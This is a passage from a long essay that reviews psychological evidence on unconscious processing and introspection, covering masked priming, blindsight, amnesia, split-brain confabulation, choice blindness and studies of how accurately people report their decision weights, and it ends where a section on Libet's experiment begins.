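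The results also do not show that unconscious processing cannot perform inference. Accuracy was only two points lower when inference was needed, and that difference was not reliable.

### The case for a more capable unconscious

The psychologist Ran Hassin, among others, believes that unconscious processing extends to high-level mental functions. Researchers have reported that people can do arithmetic, combine the meanings of words and detect their own errors with stimuli they are not aware of. Yaron and colleagues say that many findings of this kind have failed to replicate, but a replication may fail even when the effect is real.

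Averaging may hide the effects. If a masked prime speeds up half the participants and slows down the rest, the average change can be zero even though the prime affected everyone. Yaron and colleagues looked for such effects in 26 null results from 470 participants. In one of their tests, they repeatedly split each person's trials into two random halves. If a prime consistently speeds someone up, both halves should tend to show it. If the differences are only noise, the halves should match only by chance.

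This test found hidden effects in two of the 26 cases. Applied to 136 null results from other areas of psychology, it found them in 62 per cent. Most of those 136 concerned people's confidence in different answers, where individuals unsurprisingly have opposite but stable leanings. Among the 15 from ordinary cognitive psychology, it found hidden effects in a third. Individual tests had limited power, but Yaron and colleagues calculate that the tests should have found more than two hidden effects if even one in eight of the masked-stimulus datasets contained one. Averaging is therefore a poor explanation for the null results, though this does not bear on the experiments that did find effects.

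The other possibility is that experimenters, to keep participants at chance on the direct task, make the stimuli too faint to be processed even unconsciously. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, point out that blindfolding participants would also guarantee chance performance.

They therefore used primes that people sometimes saw. Forty participants were shown a masked prime that named one animal, then judged whether a second named animal was larger or smaller than a shoebox, and then rated how clearly they had seen the prime. On some trials, they judged the prime instead of the second animal. Even when they gave the lowest rating, for seeing nothing at all, they judged the prime correctly 58 per cent of the time.

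Micher and colleagues use reaction times to argue against the objection that participants had seen something but were too cautious to admit it. Clearly seen primes changed response times by nearly 30 milliseconds in both the faster and slower halves of trials. Primes that participants rated as unseen had an effect of 10 milliseconds in the faster half and none in the slower half. If participants had in fact seen some of these "unseen" primes, the slower responses should have shown some effect too.

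This is a good argument against simple mislabelling, but it does not rule out a faint experience that fades quickly. Oddly, primes that people rated as a mere glimpse had no effect on speed, though people could judge them at better than chance. Micher and colleagues suspect that participants used that rating when they had blinked or lost concentration.

Stronger evidence comes from masking experiments, described by Stockart and colleagues, in which a change in timing makes the prime harder to see but increases its effect on people's responses. If conscious perception produced the effect, the effect should weaken as the prime becomes harder to see. Some theorists think a single process could still explain this pattern, which has so far been found mostly with simple stimuli and low-level processing. It is evidence of unconscious influence on quick responses, but not of unconscious thought.

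### Blindsight

The effects in blindsight are often too large to be statistical artifacts. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost with the first demonstration, in which patients located lights they said they could not see. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues later named the condition.

*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes experiments with a patient known as DB. When asked to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, DB was only slightly accurate. He was much more accurate when he reached for it with a finger, especially if the light was large. He could also tell an X from an O at well above chance. Another patient, TN, walked along a corridor and avoided the obstacles in it.

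Blindsight patients can clearly use visual information. Like Newell and Shanks, Ian Phillips thinks they may be cautious about calling a faint impression sight. He argues that their vision is conscious but severely degraded. In signal detection theory, this kind of caution is called a conservative criterion, meaning that a person needs a strong signal before reporting that they see something.

Some patients describe their experience differently when the question changes. *The nature of blindsight* reports that some do better when asked whether they are "aware" of something than when asked whether they "see" it. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) tested a patient called GR. Their first two experiments produced the usual signs of blindsight, but the third suggested that her vision was degraded rather than unconscious.

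Others think caution cannot fully explain blindsight. Yoshida and Isa (2015, *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*) trained two macaques with damage to the visual cortex on one side. In one task, the monkeys chose where a target was, and in the other they indicated whether there was one. Their sensitivity was higher in the first task, even with a measure that removes response bias. This gap did not appear with very faint targets on the undamaged side, so blindsight seems to differ from normal vision in poor conditions.

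A defender of the degraded-vision account can say that a patient's criterion for answering "yes" is unstable as well as strict. If it drifts from trial to trial, the drift adds noise to yes-or-no answers but matters less when the patient has to choose between two options. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* mentions the more surprising finding that, with certain stimuli, a patient can do better on the blind side than on the normal side. This suggests that the two kinds of vision work differently, but vision on the blind side could still be conscious.

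The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau also challenge Phillips. They accept that a criterion is involved but place it within perception. Phillips thinks blindsight patients are like a cautious witness who glimpses a face but says he saw nobody. Michel and Lau think they are more like a smoke alarm with a high threshold, which stays silent when there is too little smoke to set it off. In their view, a signal below the perceptual criterion produces no experience to report.

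We cannot determine which comparison is right from signal detection theory alone, because both a response criterion and a perceptual one lead the patient to say "no". *Deflating inflation* makes a related complaint that Lau and a colleague, in earlier work, assume without argument that criterion responses and confidence ratings reveal what blindsight patients experience.

### Which disagreements better methods can settle

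Some of these disputes are about evidence that researchers could improve. Stockart and colleagues make ten recommendations, including using enough trials in the direct task, asking about the feature that is supposed to have the effect, and, where possible, testing awareness on the same trials as the effect. *The Uncontrust Database for Studies of Unconscious Semantic Processing and Attentional Allocation* (Schreiber, Stockart and Mudrik, 2025) catalogues 426 experiments, 289 of which tested awareness after the main experiment. By then, participants may be tired or bored and do worse on the awareness test than their earlier awareness would have allowed.

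Researchers often exclude participants who score above chance on the direct task as a precaution, but this can create false evidence of unconscious processing. Suppose everyone is slightly aware of the primes and has a true success rate of 55 per cent. In a test of 80 trials, about one person in five will score 50 per cent or less through bad luck. If the experimenter keeps only those people, the group will look unaware, but their conscious glimpses of the primes will still affect their reaction times.

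Better statistics can also help. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, point out that the usual tests check for awareness on average, but experimenters need to know whether any participant was aware. If a quarter of the participants score 56 per cent and everyone else is guessing, the average is below 52 per cent and easy to mistake for chance. They designed more powerful tests and reanalysed 79 effects from 15 papers. All the tests, old and new, gave the same result for 61 effects. For six others, only the new tests detected awareness, and for three, two standard tests detected it but the new ones did not. Undetected awareness is therefore a problem, but it probably does not explain most of the published effects.

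In *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips replies to Stockart and colleagues by imagining that everyone follows their advice. Experimenters would still find people who say they saw nothing yet guess correctly. One side would call this unconscious perception, the other unreported conscious perception, and both could accept all the data. Stockart and colleagues concede that this is partly a theoretical question. Phillips adds that better methods cannot settle whether Block was right to separate experience from access, since some theories allow experience that a person cannot report and others rule it out.

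With good methods, we can therefore learn what information affects a person and how much of it he can report. We may not be able to learn whether any experience accompanies the information he can't report. But much of the argument about the self depends only on what affects him and what he can report. Levy, for instance, excludes unconscious influences because the person cannot check them against his values. If a blindsight patient has an experience too faint to mention or use in reasoning, Levy would have the same grounds for excluding the information in it as if the patient had no experience at all.

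### Learning and memory

Evidence from memory and learning is closer to ordinary life than evidence from masked words and blind fields, because people see everything clearly but don't know what they have learned or how it affects them.

The most famous example is Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterward he could form almost no new memories of events. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. This is hard at first because the mirror reverses some of the movements. He improved over three days of practice, as other people do, though each day he did not remember doing the task before.

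Molaison was conscious of the star, the pencil and his mistakes. He kept the skill he had gained, but he could not report the practice that had produced it, however carefully anyone asked. Priming works similarly in the word-fragment tests mentioned earlier, where people with amnesia complete fragments with words they cannot remember studying.

David Shanks and others doubt that the priming results require a separate unconscious memory. Recognising a word may need a stronger memory trace than completing a fragment, and the two tests may also differ in reliability. A single weakened memory could then leave priming close to normal while recognition fails. This is a serious alternative explanation for small priming effects, but it is less convincing for mirror drawing, because it is not obvious how a weak memory of earlier sessions would guide someone's hand.

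Researchers have had more trouble showing that healthy people learn without awareness. In one common experiment, people press keys as lights come on in different positions. The lights follow a repeating sequence, and people get faster as they practise it, then slow down when it changes. Many say they noticed no sequence. But critics have found that participants often do better than chance when asked to predict the next light or pick out fragments of the sequence, so they know more about it than they report.

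Another example is contextual cueing, in which people find a target among distractors faster if the layout has appeared before, although they seem unable to recognise the repeated layouts. The double-test fallacy arises here too, because researchers often test search speed over many more trials than recognition. According to Streicher and colleagues, direct comparisons suggest that researchers have also overestimated the evidence for unconscious processing in contextual cueing.

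Newell and Shanks suggest that people tested on artificial grammars may go by similarity rather than rules. The same could be true of English speakers who say "cute old purple house". Perhaps they have no unconscious rule for ordering adjectives, only a memory of many similar phrases. Even so, most cannot explain why a different order sounds wrong. What they learned may be simpler than a rule, but the objection does not show that they can report how they use it.

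### Unconscious thought theory

In their unconscious thought theory, the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues make the bold claim that unconscious thought can make complicated decisions better than conscious thought can. They argue that conscious thought can handle only a few pieces of information at once, and that unconscious thought can weigh many more while the person attends to something else.

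The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which presents Newell and Shanks's case against the theory, describes the standard experiment. Participants read about ten or more features of several imaginary cars, one feature at a time and in random order. Some then think about the cars for a few minutes, some solve anagrams, and some choose at once. In an early study, 60 per cent of the distracted participants chose the best of four cars, compared with 25 per cent of those who had thought about the choice, which is the rate expected from guessing.

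Many researchers could not reproduce the effect. Another Dutch team then tested almost 400 people, varying factors such as the difficulty of the distracting task, the time available and the complexity of the choice. About 60 per cent chose the best option whether or not they had been distracted. A meta-analysis also showed that the evidence for the theory came from fairly small studies.

Results since then have been mixed. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, analysed data from 822 people who evaluated apartments in three experiments, and found an effect in the first two but not the third. *Not Merely Experiential* reports that people who solved anagrams made better judgements about possible roommates than people who thought about the roommates, but their final choices were no better.

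Even when the effect occurs, it need not come from unconscious thought. The people who deliberate have to recall the cars' features from memory, and may talk themselves out of a reasonable first impression. Steindorf and colleagues found that in the two experiments with an effect, people who deliberated less tended to do better. Harm from poor deliberation would explain this at least as well as a benefit from unconscious thought. Calling one car the best is also a problem, because in some studies the experimenters counted cupholders as heavily as fuel economy, and a participant who cared more about fuel could sensibly choose a different car.

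### Which capacities are well supported

The evidence for non-conscious processing is strongest for the early stages of perception and for skills. People cannot report how they see depth or keep their balance, and people with amnesia can improve at a skill without remembering the practice. There is also good evidence that simple stimuli can influence quick responses when people do not report seeing them. Blindsight patients can locate and distinguish things they deny seeing, but researchers still dispute whether they have no visual experience of them.

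The evidence that people process the meaning of words without awareness is weaker. A masked word can probably influence a simple decision a little, but no one has clearly shown that people can combine it with a story or reason from it. The evidence for unconscious deliberation is weaker still, since the largest test comparing it with conscious thought found no advantage for it.

These findings give us little reason to think that Frank unconsciously weighs up the merits of women and reaches a separate conclusion. It is more plausible that he learned to expect less of women by seeing, all his life, who holds which jobs. He could have learned this without being able to say when he learned it or how it affects him now. We can learn little about that kind of learning from experiments with masked words, because what Frank saw was never hidden from him.

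## How well people know the reasons for their choices

If a colleague asks Frank why he turned down a female candidate, he will probably have an answer. People rarely struggle to say why they took a job, liked a film or lost patience with a friend. If they get these answers by observing their own thinking, they know a good deal about what influences them, but if they are guessing, they could be sincerely wrong about themselves every day without finding out.

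### Products and causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that most of the reasons people give for their choices are guesses. They compared choosing to remembering. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name recalls it immediately, but if asked how she came up with it, she can only say that it just came to her. She is conscious of the name but not of the process that produced it. Nisbett and Wilson thought the same was true of judging and choosing, except that people who have to explain a choice seldom say it just came to them and give reasons instead.

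On this account, someone explaining a choice considers what would plausibly lead a person to make it, rather than remembering how she made it. She draws on theories about behaviour that most people around her share. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may simply know that people generally enjoy parties for that reason, and may have checked quickly that his worst enemies weren't there. His explanation could well be true, but a stranger could have given the same one.

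The best-known evidence comes from a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by were asked to pick the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer suggested that position had influenced them, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers found the effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people's choices with the stockings' smell.

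In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pair raised the rate of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Hardly anyone mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. Students said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably affected them, but for some words far more students said this than the pairs could have affected.

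People also reported influences that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. More than half of them said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower than anyone else's.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits of these studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. A student who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it may have been right about the main cause, since the word pair could have been only an additional influence. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also could not show that people would still misidentify their reasons if told beforehand to watch how they were deciding.

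### Participants and observers

If outsiders can guess people's reasons as well as the people themselves can report them, this supports the idea that people guess at their own reasons. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file said how such facts would affect their own ratings.

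Both groups were very accurate about the rating of intelligence. Readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects of the five facts, and observers' predictions at 0.98. For the other three ratings, readers' reports bore little relation to the true effects (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and observers' predictions were about as inaccurate. The two groups also agreed closely with each other on all four ratings, probably because both relied on common knowledge. Most people know that good grades suggest intelligence, but few know that we tend to think better of someone we are about to meet.

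Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

This is a sensible standard, but their experiment applied it to group averages. Suppose a good academic record impressed some readers much more than others, and each reader knew how much it had impressed her. An observer who knew only the typical effect could still match the average perfectly, so the comparison would miss what each reader knew about herself.

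### The stocking study reconsidered

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that researchers have misread the stocking study in two ways. They look for the psychological causes of the decision, when the proper target of introspection is the decision process itself. The article calls this the fallacy of "equivocal targets". They also treat reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, as introspection, which the article calls "equivocal mechanisms".

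A guess that Nisbett and Wilson made about the shoppers illustrates both points. The shoppers may have had a habit of holding off on the first items they saw in favour of later ones. A woman with this habit might notice that each pair seemed slightly nicer than the one before, and that she settled on the fourth. She could describe this correctly and still not know that the fourth pair seemed nicest because it came last. To discover that, she would have to see what happened when someone changed the order. She also gave her reasons only after announcing her choice, so she may have been relying on memory and inference instead of introspection.

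This is a good defence of introspection but a weaker one of people's explanations. If the woman says she chose the fourth pair for its finer knit, she is wrong about why she chose it, because all four pairs had the same knit. She may have observed her own thinking accurately and then explained her choice incorrectly.

The study gives little support to the idea of a hidden self. The shoppers had no secret wish for the right-hand pair or, in Sripada's terms, no care that favoured it. Chater could easily accept the result as a habit followed by an improvised reason. It is harder to accommodate for those who identify the self with what a person endorses, since the shoppers endorsed choosing by quality and wrongly believed they had done so. But the stockings did not differ in quality, so the shoppers could not have chosen by it. Their choice had to depend on something arbitrary, which might have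 had very little influence if one pair had been full of holes.

### Split-brain patients

In ordinary life we seldom know the real cause of a choice well enough to be sure that an explanation of it is false. Experiments with split-brain patients avoid this problem. Surgeons treated these patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In most of them, the left hemisphere produces speech, and each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field.

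*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a famous test in which an experimenter showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. When the patient chose matching pictures, his right hand picked a chicken and his left hand picked a shovel, which goes with snow. The experimenter asked him about his choices. He replied, "Oh, that's simple", and explained that the claw went with the chicken and that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed, rather than saying that he had no idea why he had picked the shovel. *A little history goes a long way* describes a similar case. A patient whose right hemisphere could read received the written command to stand up, and stood. When the experimenter asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

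These are clear cases of confabulation, in which someone sincerely gives a false or ungrounded explanation of their own behaviour. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga attributed them to a "left hemisphere interpreter", which *Creative brains* describes as a system for completing patterns from partial information. The term refers only to processes in the left hemisphere that produce an explanation from whatever information is available there, and nothing alerts the patient that the crucial information is missing.

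Patients do not always find an explanation. *Split-Brain*, a review of the research, describes a patient called Joe who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

The patient who picked the shovel had to make up a reason because the information about snow never reached the parts of his brain that produce speech, as it normally would in other people. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found that a very small connection can be enough to carry information between the hemispheres. They tested three patients with a fully cut corpus callosum and one, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre intact at the back. The tests included naming an object held in one hand while blindfolded, and showing on one hand the spot that matched where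 the experimenter had touched the other.

The three patients with a complete cut showed the usual signs of disconnection, but BT performed on every test as if his corpus callosum were intact. The researchers had expected him to have trouble with everything except vision, because the fibres at the back of the corpus callosum mainly connect visual areas. He was first assessed almost six years after his operation, so his brain may have reorganised by then. In any case, confabulation in split-brain patients shows how people explain themselves when they lack information, and we need other evidence to learn how often everyone else lacks it.

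*A little history goes a long way* leaves open whether all patients with a complete cut have two separate consciousnesses, or whether some have compensated in ways that change what the right hemisphere can do. This makes them an awkward example for every view of the self. If the right hemisphere is conscious, the patient may have consciously chosen the shovel but been unable to say so, and a sceptic can deny that the choice was unconscious. If it is not conscious, a defender of the endorsement view would say that the choice merely happened to him. On the whole-self view, the choice is arguably his because it drew on what he knows about snow and shovels. But it was cut off from his other thoughts about what he was doing, and under the integration test, that kind of separation is a reason not to count a state as part of the self.

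### Choice blindness

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that although Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent work on consciousness, no experimental programme was continuing it. They had introduced a method that could continue this work in people with intact brains. It tests for choice blindness, in which people fail to report that they have been given the option they rejected, and often give reasons for having chosen it.

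In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people each looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for their reasons. On three trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

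Participants caught 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at once. Including the swaps they said afterwards they had noticed, the total was no more than 26 per cent. People with unlimited time to choose caught more swaps than people with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

The experimenters also compared the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped faces. Raters who did not know which reasons were which found the two sets equally detailed, emotional and confident. After a swap, some reasons could only apply to the face the participant had not chosen. One participant who had picked a blonde woman, for example, said he chose the woman in the swapped photograph for her dark hair. Other reasons could only apply to the face originally chosen, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he chose her because she smiled.

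This method has the advantage of not depending on group averages, because the experimenter knows what each person chose each time. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm. If people explain choices they never made just as they explain their real ones, they may invent the reasons for the real ones too.

True and false explanations of a choice can sound alike, so their similarity does not show that people's everyday explanations are false. Participants may look at the photograph in their hand and name its attractive features. If nobody has swapped the photograph, those features are quite likely to be the ones that first attracted them. Answering this way would therefore give roughly true reasons in normal life, even though it gives false ones after a swap.

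People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people rejected the outcome they had wanted, with very high confidence, when they reached it through an incorrect movement. People apparently judge what they chose partly by the action they think they took.

### Noticing without saying so

Participants in a choice blindness experiment might notice the swap and keep quiet about it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) doubted that they had, and ran two experiments to test it, reported in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Across both experiments, 64 participants each made 30 choices between two pictures, and after eight of the choices the computer displayed the picture they had rejected. The picture stayed on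 the screen for five seconds before participants explained their choice, while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, the researchers revealed that some pictures had been swapped and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

In one of the experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, but later identified 84 per cent of them on the sheet. On average, each person wrongly picked less than one other pair. The ten people who never objected later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps, doing as well as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them.

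Confabulation is sincere, so someone is not confabulating if she knows that she chose the other photograph but explains choosing this one because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. Her explanation doesn't show how well she knows her reasons.

The other 23 participants chose between black-and-white faces, as in the 2005 study. They objected to 60 per cent of the swaps but later identified only 43 per cent on the sheet. They identified 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. The sheet was a poor test of what they had noticed, since they also failed to identify about half of the swaps they had objected to aloud. If they remembered the swaps they noticed silently about as well as the ones they objected to, they had noticed roughly half of the swaps they let pass, after allowing for wrong guesses. Participants noticing swaps without saying so would then account for much of the choice blindness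 in this experiment, but perhaps not all of it.

The pupil measurements are harder to interpret. In both experiments, people had wider pupils on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when they did not object. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people were surprised and knew about the swap. But a wide pupil does not show that someone knows what is wrong, and researchers who found the same effect in an earlier study attributed it to mental effort without awareness.

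The most informative trials would be those in which people neither objected to the swap nor identified it later. With the photographs, pupils were only marginally wider than usual on such trials, and only 16 of them, from 11 people, had usable pupil data, which is too few to tell whether there was an effect. With the faces, pupils did widen on such trials, but people may have noticed some of the swaps and then forgotten them. The evidence for silent noticing therefore rests mainly on what participants remembered and said.

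We should also be careful about applying these results to the 2005 study, where people objected to far fewer swaps. A participant who sees the wrong picture on a screen may suspect the computer or think he pressed the wrong key. Someone who takes a photograph from the experimenter's hand has less reason to suspect anything and may conclude that he misremembered. He may also be more reluctant to accuse the experimenter in person.

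In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested how much people's trust in the experimenter matters. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, and the faces were swapped in three of the 15 trials. The students explained each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Mouth", or they could click "I chose the other card". After the eighth trial, two-thirds of the students saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor posing as a researcher then either dealt with the problem confidently or admitted that he lacked the skills for it.

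On the next swap, 44 per cent of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the competent one and 13 per cent of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly. In two further experiments, participants formed an impression of the researchers beforehand, from an actor in the waiting room or from an online welcome message. Those with a poor impression reported the first swap more often, but this effect also faded.

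Participants in these two later experiments who expected the researcher to be incompetent were also slightly more likely to report swaps that had not happened. This suggests they needed less evidence to say that something was wrong. But doubts about the researcher may also have led people to trust their own memories more. Even among the students who had just watched the researcher fail, over half did not report the swap.

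Chater uses choice blindness to argue that people have no stable preferences. The photograph experiment weakens that argument, because most participants still knew which picture they had preferred, even after explaining why they liked the other one. The whole-self view does not depend on people keeping a preference between two strangers' faces, which is a very shallow preference. It would be harder to defend if people didn't notice when others reversed their deepest convictions. The evidence on this is mixed. Grassi and colleagues cite studies in which people noticed swaps more often on subjects they felt strongly about, but also one by Hall and colleagues in which people accepted reversed versions of moral opinions they had just expressed.

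When people really miss a swap, they sincerely approve of a choice they did not make, so later approval can't be what makes a choice someone's own. Frankfurt could reply that these participants were approving of a face, not of the desire that moved them, but their mistake still shows that a person can feel that he endorses his choice while being wrong about what he chose.

### Accurate reports of everyday choices

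Most of the experiments described so far were designed to make people fail. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, instead measured how well people understand one common kind of choice, in which they weigh several features of each option. Their five studies involved 1,144 people in the United States. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two real films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it.

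Afterwards they said how much each attribute had mattered to them. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

- deciding by a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered
- noting which option was better on each attribute, but not by how much.

The researchers then worked out how each person had actually chosen by fitting mathematical models to the 100 choices. In the standard model, the value of an option is

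value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the option's score on an attribute and each w is the weight the person gives to that attribute. The fitted weights are those that best predict the person's choices. Other models used the same formula but built in one or more of the shortcuts. Only about 40 per cent of participants fitted the standard model best. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone chose this way, so they probably underestimated how well people knew what they were doing.

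A small example shows how to compare reported and fitted weights. Suppose a woman says that size had a weight of 0.9 for her, the kitchen 0.5 and the decor 0.1. Her choices give fitted weights of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2. Both sets average 0.5, so we subtract 0.5 from each weight, which leaves 0.4, 0 and −0.4 for her reports and 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3 for the fitted weights. Multiplying these in pairs and adding gives 0.20 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.32. The correlation is

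r = 0.32 / √(0.32 × 0.38) ≈ 0.92

where 0.32 and 0.38 under the root are the sums of the squares of each set. Her mean error is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.13.

She has overrated the kitchen but has everything in the right order. She could have been wrong about which mattered more, the kitchen or the decor, and the correlation could still have been 0.80, as it would have been if she had reported 0.1 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the decor.

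Morris and colleagues found the following averages. Everyone saw the same pairs of homes in the first study, and each person saw a different set in the second.

| | Homes, same pairs | Homes, different pairs | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation of reported and fitted weights** | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| **Mean error in the weights** | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| **Named their whole method correctly** | 35% | 36% | 47% |
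| **Correlation for paid observers** | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |

About half the participants in the studies of homes decided by a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a perfect correlation. Without them, the average correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

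The experts were more accurate about the method, predicting that 36 per cent of people would describe theirs correctly. That is about twice the rate expected from guessing, but it means most people got at least one of the three shortcuts wrong. People knew more about which factors they had considered than about how they had used them to decide.

In the two remaining studies, each observer saw all 100 choices that one participant had made and earned more money for describing that participant's weights and method more accurately. The choosers earned nothing extra for accuracy but still described both more accurately than the observers did. This result meets the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977, and the test was harder than theirs because their observers had only a summary of the situation. The studies also compared each chooser with an observer of that person's choices, which avoids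 the problem with averages.

The choosers may not have got this advantage from introspection. A woman may already know that she hates small homes and infer that size affected her choice. Morris and colleagues accept that they have not ruled this out, but they think it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate. Observers also did no better when they resembled the chooser in ways such as age and background. The uncertainty matters less for the question of the self than for a theory of introspection, because on either explanation people know something about what influences their choices that an observer of those choices does not.

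However, these conditions made accuracy easier. People choosing a real home don't get a table of nine labelled attributes, and they are seldom told to watch how they are choosing. Accuracy also varied widely, from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate. So Frank's confidence that he understands himself is weak evidence that he does.

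These results are compatible with the stocking study. The shoppers missed the influence of position, which hardly anyone would consider a reason for choosing stockings. Participants in the later studies reported only on the nine attributes they were shown, all of them ordinary reasons for a choice. Someone could have reported all nine weights perfectly without noticing that she also tended to pick whichever home was on the right.

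### Knowing what one weighs and why

Suppose Frank took a test like this with job applicants. He says he gave past results a weight of 0.9, experience 0.5 and being a man 0. The weights fitted to his choices are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The correlation is 0.99, which would put him among the most accurate people in the study, but he has missed the one influence that would make his decisions sexist. Someone with a high score knows most of what he weighs, but may still miss the influence that matters most. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may do worse in social choices, since they may be motivated to stay ignorant of their biases or unwilling to admit them.

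People can also know how heavily they weigh something without knowing why. A woman may correctly report that size mattered most in her choice of a home, but not know whether she wants space for the children she hopes to have or wants to impress her sister. Either motive could produce the same fitted weights. Sripada's man with the puritanical upbringing could likewise know how heavily he weighs sexual propriety but be wrong about why.

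Forgetting where a preference came from, as in Newell and Shanks's example of the diner and his spinach, matters less than being wrong about a present motive. The woman can still know what she wants the space for now even if she has forgotten that she shared a cramped bedroom as a child. But if she is wrong about what she wants it for, her choice may express something other than what she thinks.

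The accurate reports help the endorsement view because they suggest that people can often tell which considerations they act on, as they must if they are to approve or reject them. Levy's requirement is also easier to meet than the older experiments suggested, because someone who can readily report the weight he gives a consideration can compare that weight with his values. But the woman who approves of choosing a home for its size has not thereby approved of her further motive, which is to impress her sister.

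The whole-self view can accept that people are often right about their reasons, since it requires only that they can be wrong. Doris's claim that such errors are routine now looks too strong for this kind of choice. Carruthers could explain the choosers' advantage over observers by saying that the choosers also interpreted their own inner speech and feelings, which the observers could not perceive. The whole-self view is most useful where people cannot fully report their reasons, as when someone knows how much weight they gave a factor but not their motive for doing so.

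These findings support Newell and Shanks most. People could report much of what had guided their choices when researchers told them in advance to pay attention and asked specific questions soon afterwards. The findings are harder for Chater to explain. The researchers modelled each person as keeping the same weights throughout the 100 choices, and found no strong sign that this was wrong. Chater could reply that each choice set a precedent for the next, but a preference that steady is hard to distinguish from one the person simply has.

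To find out whether gender affects his decisions, Frank would have to do roughly what the researchers did and compare men and women he has assessed who were otherwise alike. With enough cases, he could estimate how much being a man had counted in a candidate's favour. He still would not know whether this was because he expects women to do the job worse or because he dislikes the thought of working under a woman.

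## How far conscious intention controls thought and action

Even if Frank knows exactly what he weighs when he compares two candidates, his conscious intention to hire one of them might have no effect on what he does. His brain may already have made the decision, and the intention may be a by-product that comes afterwards. If so, anyone who identifies the self with conscious choice would have to say that the self does very little. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from a much simpler act, moving a finger.

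### Libet's experiment

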